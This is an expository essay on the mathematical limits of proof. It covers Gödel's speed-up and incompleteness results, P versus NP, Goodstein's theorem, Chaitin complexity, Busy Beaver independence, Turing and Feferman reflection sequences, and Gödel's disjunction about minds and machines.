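A new axiom can shorten proofs by any amount we specify. Gödel announced a result of this kind in a short 1936 note on the length of proofs. He considered moving from a system for reasoning about numbers to one that also covers sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function, each such move shortens some proofs by more than that function allows. *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* (2009) credits him with demonstrating this speed-up for statements of arithmetic.

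Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later proved a version for a single new axiom, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of it. Let A be a sentence that PA does not prove. For every computable function g, some theorem of PA has a proof of some length n when A is added as an axiom, but no proof of length g(n) or less without A.

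To see why, take any sentence S and consider "A or S". With A as an axiom, that sentence has a proof of about two lines. PA alone proves it exactly when S follows from PA together with "not A". If g limited how much longer the proof could be without A, a finite search would decide what follows from PA and "not A". But no procedure decides the theorems of a consistent system that contains PA, so for some S the shortest proof without A is longer than g's limit.

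The proof does not assume that A is true. If PA is sound, the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is false, yet it satisfies the condition and shortens some proofs just as drastically. The fact that an axiom shortens proofs is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

The theorems in this argument are also artificial, since few people want to know whether "A or S" is true. In practice, stronger systems vary in how much they shorten proofs. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* discusses primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system for reasoning about finite calculations. Allowing induction for Σ₁ properties shortens some of its proofs by more than an exponential factor. Several stronger systems that also cover sets provide no significant further shortening.

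### Gödel's letter and P versus NP

In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked a different question, about how hard it is to find a proof of a given length. The letter came to light around 1989. According to Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, it contains what can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem.

Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, imagined a machine that determines whether a formula F has a proof of n symbols. He let φ(n) be the number of steps the machine needs for the hardest formula, and asked how slowly φ(n) could grow for the best possible machine. If the machine checks every string, φ(n) grows exponentially. If φ(n) could grow only as fast as n or n², he wrote, machines could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. One would pick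 n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further. For n = 1,000, n² is a million steps, while checking every string would mean checking 10¹³⁰¹ strings.

Gödel thought this entirely possible. It would replace a search through N candidates with about log N or (log N)² steps, and he knew of reductions on that scale in other finite problems, such as deciding whether a number differs from some perfect square by a multiple of a given prime.

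In modern terms, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Does F have a proof of at most n symbols?" is in NP if n counts towards the problem's size, because the proof is the solution to check. A polynomial-time method for answering this question would give one for every other problem in NP, so P equals NP exactly if such a method exists.

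The P versus NP problem was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but expects no proof in his lifetime, from people or machines, because a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm. A reader replied that the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres once looked hopeless for a similar reason, because a proof had to rule out every arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

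Scott Aaronson is more hopeful about a proof. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote him as writing a day later that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

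Whether P equals NP might matter less for everyday proof-finding than Gödel supposed. In October 2026 Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. The hypothesis was that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n, but the new algorithm's steps grow more slowly. OpenAI had announced a similar result. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, so it saves nothing on any input that a computer could store. Fortnow points out that P could likewise equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use. AI models also already find proofs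 without a general method, and Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had failed to imagine this a few years earlier.

Even the machine Gödel hoped for would not remove the earlier limits. It could find a proof quickly relative to the proof's length, but it could not write out a proof of Con(googol) in PA. If it reported that a sentence had no proof of up to n symbols, there might still be one of n + 1. No computable rule can choose, for every sentence, an n large enough that finding no proof of up to n symbols means there is no proof at all. There might also be good reason to keep thinking after the search fails, because a person could look for a short proof in a stronger system, as Boolos did.

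### Limits that more computing does not remove

Enough computing would find a proof of any provable sentence, but there is no general way to calculate from the sentence how much is enough, and no single amount is enough for all sentences. A reasoner with a computer a googol times faster would settle more questions but still leave some provable sentences unproved. Lloyd's figure covers only the universe's past, so the physical limit may loosen with time. Better hardware still would not provide a computable bound on the search, because it is a theorem that none exists.

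A defender of the computing view can fairly reply that "only a lack of computing" describes where the uncertainty comes from, without implying that anyone could remove it. But this makes the word "only" less reassuring. People know in advance that calculating the googolth digit of pi would end, and roughly how long it would take, but when a sentence's shortest proof is extremely long, they may have no way of knowing that more computing would settle the question.

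## The view that some truths lie beyond any search in a fixed system

Gödel proved in 1931 that in systems like PA, some sentences have no proof, however long the search goes on. People who think that some mathematical uncertainty is permanent usually start from his theorem, which is easiest to derive from Turing's later result about halting programs.

### From the halting problem to incompleteness

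Suppose somebody had a program H that could determine whether any given program halts when it receives its own code as input. They could use H to write another program, D, which takes the code of a program P, loops forever if H outputs that P halts on its own code, and halts if H outputs that P doesn't. When D receives its own code, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that it halts, and halts if H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong about D either way, so no such program H exists.

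For any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can check, there is some program and input for which the system proves neither "this program halts" nor "this program never halts." Suppose instead that a system proved one of the two for every program and input. A computer could then find out whether a particular program halts by listing the system's theorems until one of the two sentences appeared. One always would, and it would be true because the system is sound. But no procedure can decide whether every program halts, so no such system can exist.

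Aaronson, in *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*, recommends this route for computer science students because it avoids the messy work of expressing "provable" as a statement about numbers. Valmari (2014), in *A Simple Character String Proof of the “True but Unprovable” Version*, gives a similar argument in full, first for strings of characters and then for numbers. Valmari concludes that any such system "either proves a false sentence or fails to prove a true sentence".

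If a program halts, PA can prove that it does, so the programs PA leaves undecided must all run forever. The truths that PA misses here are therefore Π₁ sentences of the form "this program never halts". Computational Complexity's *Turing Machines and Godel's Theorems* (2003) reaches the same point for ZFC. A machine can list every sentence of this form that ZFC proves, but no machine can list every true one. So if ZFC proves only true sentences of this form, there are some true ones it can't prove.

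### Gödel's sentence and Rosser's repair

Gödel's own proof produces a specific missing sentence. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Incompleteness is beyond the logic of provability*, describes it as a claim about a program. The program goes through all the proofs in PA, looking for a proof of a certain sentence G, and stops if it finds one. G is the sentence "this program runs forever". (The definition looks circular, but programmers know how to write a program that reconstructs its own code.)

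If PA proved G, the program would find the proof and stop. PA would then also prove that the program stops, which contradicts G. So if PA is consistent, it has no proof of G, the program runs forever, and G is true.

Showing that PA doesn't refute G is harder. A refutation would be a proof that the program stops, when in fact it never does. Consistency alone doesn't rule this out, because a consistent system can prove a false Σ₁ sentence. Gödel therefore assumed a stronger condition, ω-consistency. An ω-consistent system never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks it.

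Some consistent systems refute their own Gödel sentences, such as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". An inconsistent system proves everything, so the enlarged system proves that it has a proof of its own Gödel sentence, and therefore that the program looking for one will stop. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the program runs forever.

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser closed the gap with a different sentence, R, which is "this program prints 'true'". This time the program looks for a proof and a refutation of R at the same time. It prints "false" if it finds a proof first and "true" if it finds a refutation first.

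Suppose PA is consistent. If PA proves R, it doesn't also refute R, so the program finds the proof and prints "false". PA can verify this run step by step, so it also proves that the program doesn't print "true", which refutes R. If PA refutes R, the program finds the refutation and prints "true". PA can verify this run too, so it also proves R. Both cases contradict PA's consistency, so PA neither proves nor refutes R, and the program never prints anything.

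Aaronson gives a version of Rosser's theorem that also limits what a reasoner could do by guessing. It concerns programs that answer "yes" or "no" if they ever stop. A predictor must output the answer each program will give when it receives its own code. If the program never stops, either prediction is acceptable, but the predictor must still make one. No program can do this for every case, because another program could run the predictor on its input and give the opposite answer. When that program receives its own code, it stops and gives the answer the predictor ruled out.

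A complete and consistent extension of PA with checkable proofs would give us such a predictor. For each program, the predictor would search for a proof or a refutation of "this program answers 'yes'". Completeness guarantees that the search ends, and consistency guarantees the right result for every program that stops, because PA can verify the run. So no such extension exists. A reasoner can't avoid incompleteness by choosing arbitrary answers to the undecidable questions, because no algorithm can answer all of them and stay right about everything that a finite calculation can check.

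Juliette Kennedy, a philosopher interviewed in Wolchover's *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026), calls PA "essentially incomplete" for this reason. Adding axioms never completes it, as long as the result is consistent and a machine can still recognise the axioms.

### Why a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency

Gödel's second theorem comes from carrying out the argument about G inside PA. That argument showed that if PA is consistent, the program looking for a proof of G never stops. The argument uses only finite reasoning about programs and proofs, which PA can formalise, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved "PA is consistent", it would prove G. The program would then find that proof and stop, so PA would be inconsistent. The personal website defuse.ca gives a similar proof and argues that it is no harder to follow than the proof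 of Turing's theorem.

Even if PA could prove its own consistency, the proof would not have given Hilbert the reassurance he wanted, because an inconsistent PA would prove the same sentence.

A different system can supply the missing proof. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, gives a computer-checked proof of the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. His proof uses part of the type theory behind the Lean proof assistant. But it won't reassure someone who seriously doubts ZF, because Lean's theory makes stronger assumptions. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that for a large class of statements about numbers and sets of numbers, Lean proves exactly what ZFC proves with the added axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove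 they exist.

### When an unprovable sentence must be true

A Π₁ sentence that is independent of PA must be true, because PA would refute it by calculation if it had a counterexample. People can therefore reasonably doubt such a sentence only until someone shows that it is independent, which weakens the simplest argument for permanent uncertainty.

The inference fails for Π₂ sentences. One example is the claim that PA has arbitrarily long proofs of "0 = 1", meaning that for every number n there is a proof of "0 = 1" with more than n symbols. This has the same form as the claim that there are arbitrarily large twin primes. The claim about PA is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", because any proof of "0 = 1" can be made longer by adding useless lines. If PA is sound, the claim is false. But PA can't refute it, because that would prove PA's consistency, and PA can't prove it either, because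 a sound system proves nothing false. So the claim is independent of PA and false.

Even for Gödel's sentence, people sometimes infer truth from unprovability too quickly. In the informal introduction to his 1931 paper, Gödel wrote that his sentence is true because it attributes unprovability to itself and is in fact unprovable. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (Lajevardi and Salehi, 2023) shows that this reasoning is invalid without further assumptions.

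One example is the system made of PA and the axiom "PA is inconsistent". It proves that "0 = 1" is false and that "0 = 1" is provable in the system, so it also refutes "'0 = 1' is unprovable". Since it refutes both sentences, it proves them equivalent. In this system, "0 = 1" therefore counts as a sentence that attributes unprovability to itself. If PA is consistent, "0 = 1" is unprovable in this system but still false.

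The reasoning works if the system is sound. Lajevardi and Salehi also note that it works for Π₁ sentences like Gödel's in any ω-consistent system. Gödel's theorems don't depend on this reasoning.

### Theorems about numbers that PA misses

Gödel's and Rosser's sentences are about proofs, and logicians designed them to be undecidable. Two theorems from the second half of the twentieth century make it harder to believe that PA proves every truth anybody would care about apart from sentences like these.

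Reuben Goodstein took the first step towards one of them in 1944, with a result about a simple game with numbers. The player writes a number as a sum of powers of 2, and writes the exponents in the same way. The player then changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1. Next, the player writes the result in the same way using powers of 3, changes every 3 to a 4, subtracts 1, and so on.

The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps rising for an extremely long time. Goodstein proved that every starting number eventually leads to 0, although the sequence from 4 takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps.

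To see why the sequence from 4 comes down, look at how many of each power it contains:

- 26 = 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2
- 41 = 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1
- 60 = 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 + 0
- 83 = 2 × 6² + 1 × 6 + 5

The coefficients are (2, 2, 2), then (2, 2, 1), (2, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 5). If we compare them from left to right, like words in a dictionary, each list is lower than the one before it. Changing the base makes the number larger but doesn't change the coefficients, and subtracting 1 always lowers the list. The last coefficient can rise only when an earlier one falls, and the earlier ones can't fall forever, so the sequence must reach 0.

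For larger starting numbers, the exponents can also grow with the base, so a list of fixed length is no longer enough. Goodstein ranked the expressions with infinite ordinals, which extend the counting numbers while still ensuring that every decreasing sequence ends.

In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, the Π₂ sentence that the Goodstein sequence from every starting number reaches 0. PA does prove each individual case, such as "The sequence from 4 reaches 0", because each is a true Σ₁ sentence. If PA proves that a program halts on every input, there is a limit to how fast the program's running time can grow, and the lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually outgrow every such limit.

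Paris and Leo Harrington had found another example in 1977. It is a variation on Ramsey's theorem, whose best-known case is that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. In general, if we sort all the pairs from a large enough collection into a fixed number of classes, some group of a size we chose beforehand will have all its pairs in one class. The same is true for triples and larger combinations, and PA proves the theorem.

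Paris and Harrington numbered the members 1, 2, 3, ... and required the smaller group to have at least as many members as its lowest number, so {3, 8, 20} qualifies but {4, 8, 20} does not. The theorem is still true with this requirement, but they showed that PA's consistency can be derived within PA from the strengthened theorem. By Gödel's second theorem, PA therefore cannot prove the strengthened theorem unless PA is inconsistent.

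Both theorems are Π₂, so their independence from PA is no reason to think they are true. Mathematicians accept them because both have proofs that use infinite sets and can be formalised in ZFC. A reasoner limited to PA could search forever without settling either theorem, even though a student can read the set-theoretic proof in an afternoon.

### Almost certain but never proved

Gregory Chaitin found another kind of unprovable truth in the 1970s. Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* defines the complexity of a string of 0s and 1s as the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates it.

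A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a very short program prints it. Most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

Chaitin proved that every consistent system of the usual kind has a limit L such that the system never proves any particular string to have complexity greater than L. Suppose a program that lists and checks all PA proofs takes 10,000 bits. We add an instruction to stop at the first proof of a sentence of the form "x has complexity greater than 11,000" and print x. The number 11,000 takes 14 bits to write, so the whole program can easily stay below 11,000 bits.

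If PA proved any such sentence, this program would print the string x. But then x would have a program shorter than 11,000 bits, and the sentence would be false. The sentence is Π₁, because it says that no program of up to 11,000 bits ever prints x, and a consistent PA proves no false Π₁ sentences. So PA proves no sentence of this form, and we can take L to be 11,000.

If someone tosses a fair coin L + 21 times (11,021 times in this example) and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the result is one of 2^(L+21) equally likely strings. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2²⁰ of the strings, or about one in a million, have complexity L or less. Before the coin is tossed, one can be more than 99.9999% sure that the string will have complexity greater than L, but PA will not prove this for any string that comes up.

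Searching can only reduce this confidence. Running enough programs will reveal a short one that prints the string if it exists, but otherwise the search continues forever without confirming anything.

The one-in-a-million figure comes from the coin rather than from mathematics, so someone who received a string from an unknown source would have no such figure. Even with a fair coin, we would lose our confidence if all 11,021 tosses came up heads, because a short program can print that string. But if the string looks ordinary, high confidence is reasonable, and the small remaining doubt concerns a definite mathematical fact. If the string is complex, no amount of searching in PA will remove that doubt.

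Chaitin's number Ω gives an example closer to the digits of pi. Ω is the probability that a program halts if a fair coin chooses its bits one at a time. Each halting program of n bits adds 1/2ⁿ to the total. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total below 1.)

Anyone who knew the first N bits of Ω could determine which programs of up to N bits halt. They would run all programs in parallel and add each one's contribution when it halted. Once the total reached the value of those N bits, no other program of up to N bits could halt, because it would add at least 1/2ᴺ and push the total above Ω. No program can determine which programs halt for every N, so no program can calculate the bits of Ω one after another, the way one can calculate the digits of pi.

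Chaitin concludes that it takes N bits of axioms to determine N bits of Ω, so a sound system can settle only finitely many bits of Ω. He describes the bits as "true for no reason", which goes further than the theorem, since Ω's precise definition fixes every bit. But the bits are a better example of lasting uncertainty than Gödel's sentence. "This bit of Ω is 1" is not in general equivalent to a Π₁ sentence, so learning that PA leaves it undecided doesn't tell us whether it is true.

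### From hard to impossible with small machines

The Busy Beaver numbers make it possible to look for the point where a fixed system can no longer prove the answer. They are defined using Turing machines, which read and write 0s and 1s on an endless row of cells. A machine has a fixed number of states. Its current state and the symbol in the current cell determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n), in effect, as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts when started with all cells at 0.

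Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it had halted. So no program can calculate S(n) for every n, although each value is a definite whole number.

The first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for S(4) seemed "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof of its value in 1983. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that S(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved it using the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq.

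There are more than 16 trillion five-state machines. The researchers left out redundant ones, which reduced the number to analyse to 181,385,789. The machines that halt were easy, because a computer can run 47,176,870 steps quickly. The researchers had to prove that the others never halt. Their main method was to find a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. A machine that starts in such a set can never halt.

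Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an infinite loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine step by step. According to bbchallenge's 2024 announcement, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in about 10 hours.

ZF eventually cannot solve the problem as the machines get larger. In 2016 Stefan O'Rear built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and halts only if it finds one. Suppose ZF is consistent and proves that S(748) is some number b. ZF could then verify that O'Rear's machine is still running after b steps, and conclude that it never halts. ZF would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(748).

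ZF can refute every wrong value b. If b is too small, some machine halts after more than b steps, and ZF can verify its run. If b is too large, a finite check can confirm that no 748-state machine halts after exactly b steps. A search in ZF would therefore rule out the wrong values one by one, but it would never confirm the right one.

Since then, people have built much smaller machines that halt only if ZF is inconsistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists them, along with any formal proofs that they work as intended. The table shows some of the main ones.

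| States | Date | Builder | Formal proof listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | No |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | No |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | No |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Yes |

Blanchard and colleagues described the 636- and 432-state results as "pending verification". In a comment on the 432-state machine, Shawn Ligocki said he knew of no attempt at formal verification and thought that small bugs were possible because the constructions are so technical. In another comment, Matthew House explained why the machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, "assuming it has no bugs". The machine searches for a contradiction in ZF without one of its axioms, but a contradiction in ZFC could be translated into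 one in that smaller system.

With the October 2026 machines, these doubts no longer matter for the Busy Beaver numbers. Adding unused states to the 215-state machine does not change what it does, so its formal proof also shows that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove the value of S(432), S(636) or S(748), even if the earlier machines contain mistakes.

Part of the recent progress came from finding simpler systems to search. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, noted that the 230-state machine works with a surprisingly small theory that is consistent exactly if ZFC is. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on news of a 192-state machine for New Foundations, an alternative set theory. That machine doesn't lower the limit for ZF, because ZF can prove New Foundations consistent.

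ZF can prove the value of S(5). Coq's theory is stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, the Coq proof uses no technique that ZF couldn't formalise. So ZF first fails to prove a value of S between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF already fails at 20 states, and PA at 10. S(6) is still unsolved, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*.

A large number of states doesn't make a particular machine's behaviour unprovable. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. A proof of the hypothesis would show that this machine runs forever, but it wouldn't give the value of S(744). Proving that value would require proving whether each 744-state machine halts, including those that search for contradictions in ZF.

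### One missing truth for each system

Gödel and Rosser showed that for each consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a truth the system cannot prove. It does not follow that the same truth is unprovable in every such system, since anyone can add the missing truth as an axiom.

The logician Rachael Alvir makes a similar point in Wolchover's article. She notes that Gödel wrote in 1931 that his undecidable sentences were undecidable only relative to one system, and she argues that the theorems alone cannot show that a particular mathematical question has no answer. In the same article, the philosopher Panu Raatikainen says that our current methods cannot solve some mathematical problems even in principle. The two claims are compatible because Raatikainen is talking only about current methods, and he adds that progress may require new concepts.

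This still refutes the strongest form of the computing view. Suppose a reasoner runs a fixed program forever and accepts sentences as it goes. If everything it accepts about numbers is true, there are other truths about numbers that it will never accept, even with time to find every proof available to it. Letting the program add new axioms by a fixed rule doesn't help, because a machine could still list everything the program accepts, and the incompleteness theorem applies to that list too.

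But people can be confident of truths that a system can't prove. Most mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true. They have no doubts about Goodstein's theorem, because set theory proves it. For a string produced by 11,021 coin tosses, a reasonable person can be almost certain of a sentence that PA will never prove.

The value of S(748) is a better candidate for permanent uncertainty. It is a definite number, and ZF can refute every wrong value but cannot prove the right one. A system with the right value as an axiom would prove it immediately, but nobody knows which value that is. Settling the question would require a good reason to accept axioms beyond ZF, and a longer search in ZF would not provide one.

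## Whether new axioms could settle everything

A new axiom could settle the value of S(748), but only if people had a good reason to accept it. The philosopher Peter Koellner uses the same condition in *On the question of absolute undecidability* (2010), which defines a statement as absolutely undecidable if no set of justified axioms settles it.

Gödel thought that an ideal mathematician could settle every mathematical statement. Pessimists think that even an ideal mathematician would stay uncertain about some truths forever. Pluralists think that some sentences have no single truth value, because equally good kinds of mathematics give different answers. If pluralists are right, someone who wonders whether such a sentence is true isn't missing any fact.

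### Adding consistency statements

Anyone who believes that everything PA proves is true should also believe that PA is consistent, although PA cannot prove it. Adding "PA is consistent" as an axiom gives a stronger system. That system cannot prove its own consistency either, so we can repeat the step. Turing asked how far this process could go in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939).

Stage 0 is PA, stage 1 adds "stage 0 is consistent", stage 2 adds "stage 1 is consistent", and so on. Stage ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, combines the axioms of all these stages. It cannot prove its own consistency, so the sequence continues with stage ω + 1, which adds "stage ω is consistent". In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson describes the result as an infinite tower of theories and sees no reason to stop at any particular height.

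Believing that PA is consistent is not enough to justify repeatedly adding consistency statements to it. Cheng (2019) points out in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that a consistent system can become inconsistent when we add the statement that it is consistent. One example is PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which proves its own inconsistency and so contradicts the added statement. Someone who believes that all of PA's theorems are true avoids this problem, because each added statement is then true too.

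Turing proved that this process reaches every true Π₁ sentence by stage ω + 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, some version of stage ω + 1 proves it. So it seems that no Π₁ truth is absolutely unprovable, since each follows from PA and a series of consistency statements that anyone who trusts PA should accept.

The difficulty with "some version" is that many different programs can list the same axioms, and it may be far from obvious that they do. A sentence of arithmetic cannot contain infinitely many axioms, so "stage ω is consistent" has to refer to a program that lists them.

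A simplified version of Turing's method shows how much this matters. Suppose a program lists the axioms of PA one at a time, and before listing each one, it checks whether the next even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. If one isn't, the program adds "0 = 1" to the list. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA, and the sentence "the axioms on this program's list are consistent" is true. Adding that sentence to PA gives a very short proof of the conjecture, because a counterexample would put "0 = 1" on the list and make the list inconsistent.

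Everything on the list in Turing's own construction has to come from the sequence, so he can't simply insert "0 = 1". His program lists the axioms of stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it finds a counterexample, it jumps ahead and lists the axioms of stage ω + 1, including "stage ω is consistent". Stage ω would then prove its own consistency, and so be inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 rules out that inconsistency, so it proves that there is no counterexample.

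Nobody could use this method to learn that Goldbach's conjecture is true, because they would already have to know that the program never finds a counterexample before they could accept the new axiom as a harmless statement about PA. If the conjecture is false, the same method still produces a "proof" of it from a false axiom. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) quotes Turing's remark that the theorem "as usual is of no value", because anyone who used it to prove Fermat's last theorem would be assuming it.

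Turing had also hoped to measure a theorem's depth by the number of stages needed to prove it. His completeness result ruled out the simplest version of this idea, because stage ω + 1 is enough for every true Π₁ sentence. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) calls the result a "mixed blessing" for this reason.

### Feferman's stronger sequence

Adding consistency statements to PA cannot make every arithmetical truth provable. These statements are Π₁ sentences, and even PA together with all true Π₁ sentences doesn't prove Goodstein's theorem, which is Π₂.

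Turing also considered local reflection, which adds the axiom "if PA proves S, then S" for each sentence S. He conjectured that repeating this would eventually prove every arithmetical truth. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) reports that the logician Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962. If PA proves S, the new axiom adds nothing. Otherwise, the axiom follows from the true Π₁ sentence "PA does not prove S". So local reflection proves nothing that doesn't already follow from PA and the true Π₁ sentences, and the same is true at later stages.

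Feferman then showed that a slightly different principle is enough. For each property that PA can express, uniform reflection adds the axiom that, for every number n, if PA proves that n has the property, then n has it. The words "for every number" make it much stronger. For example, PA can prove that, for every n, it has a proof that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0. Goodstein's theorem then follows by uniform reflection in one step.

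One can prove any true sentence of arithmetic by repeating uniform reflection along a suitable sequence. Pakhomov and his co-authors worked out how long the sequences need to be. If the twin prime conjecture is true, a sequence of length ω + 1 proves it, and some other Π₂ truths need a sequence at least that long.

In their simplest proof, the information comes from the ordering used to add new axioms. Given any arithmetical sentence S, they construct a computable ordering of numbers that has no infinite descent exactly if S is true. They then add reflection principles step by step along this ordering. The resulting system proves a form of induction that is valid only if the ordering has no infinite descent, and S follows from it.

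This last part of the argument works even if the ordering has an infinite descent, so we can also start with a false sentence and get a sequence of additions that "proves" it. One sequence leads to the twin prime conjecture and another leads to its negation. To find out which one to trust, we would need to know which ordering has no infinite descent, and that is just as hard as settling the conjecture.

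Choosing one sequence of new axioms in advance doesn't help either. If a computer could follow it, the whole sequence would amount to a single formal system, which would miss some Π₁ truths. Feferman showed that some infinitely long sequences yield every arithmetical truth, but Walsh notes that identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths.

### Additions that people have reasons to accept

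An optimist could reply that mathematicians don't choose axioms by such artificial methods. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes the more natural route that Gödel had in mind. PA is about numbers. A stronger system that also covers sets of numbers proves PA consistent. A system that covers sets of those sets proves the second system consistent, and the pattern continues into set theory. At each step, people have reasons to accept the new axioms, and those reasons don't depend on the sentence they want to prove.

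It would be much more interesting if natural steps like these reached every Π₁ truth. But nobody knows how to state this precisely enough to prove or refute it, because there is no general definition of a natural sequence. Logicians have many examples that they agree are natural, up to quite large infinite ordinals, and they can also recognise artificial ones.

The results of Turing and Feferman show that every arithmetical truth can be proved using some sequence of reflection principles. But absolute provability also requires that people could have a reason to choose the right sequence, which the results don't show. They therefore support the optimists' position less than they first seem to.

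### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". Both could be true. Diophantine problems are about whole-number solutions to polynomial equations. The mind he meant is an idealised one that has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes.

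His argument assumes that everything the idealised mind can prove is true. K is the set of all these provable sentences. Suppose a machine could list exactly the sentences in K. The incompleteness theorem implies that there would be a truth about numbers that the machine never lists. The mind couldn't prove that truth, because K contains only what the machine lists, and couldn't refute it, because K contains no falsehoods. The truth would therefore be absolutely unprovable. So if there are no absolutely unprovable truths, no machine can list K.

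Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that there are no absolutely unsolvable problems, but admitted he could prove neither. He thought a proof of the first claim might become possible once people understood the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove that the mind can do something no machine can. They argued that for any machine, a person can see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the machine cannot prove it. But the sentence is true only if the machine is consistent, and a person may not know whether it is. In 2018, Koellner gave the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom, which is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew then whether it was. The same is true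 of PA with Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open. Anyone who could tell whether each such system is consistent could settle every Π₁ question, so Lucas and Penrose would have to assume their conclusion from the start.

Koellner also examined whether a better argument might succeed. He used a formal theory with deliberately generous assumptions about the idealised mind. The mind knows every truth of pure logic and whatever follows by logic from things it knows, it knows only truths, and it knows that it knows them. The logician William Reinhardt had shown that Gödel's disjunction follows from these assumptions and the usual rules for truth, and that the assumptions are compatible with the mind being a machine. Timothy Carlson later proved that the mind could even know that it is a machine, although it could not know which one.

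These results rule out a proof from those assumptions, but not one from stronger assumptions. In a second paper, Koellner tried a theory in which statements about truth can apply to other statements about truth, which is closer to what Gödel had hoped for. Cheng reports that this theory still proves the disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half. Koellner concluded that the two halves either have no definite meaning or are themselves good candidates for absolute undecidability.

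Feferman criticised Gödel's argument in 2006 for identifying the mind with the set of sentences it can prove, which leaves out how people find proofs. Their search need not resemble a machine listing theorems, even if all the proofs follow fixed rules. He also suggested, as a possibility between Gödel's alternatives, that people might rely on a small, fixed number of principles that they can apply to new concepts as they come to understand them.

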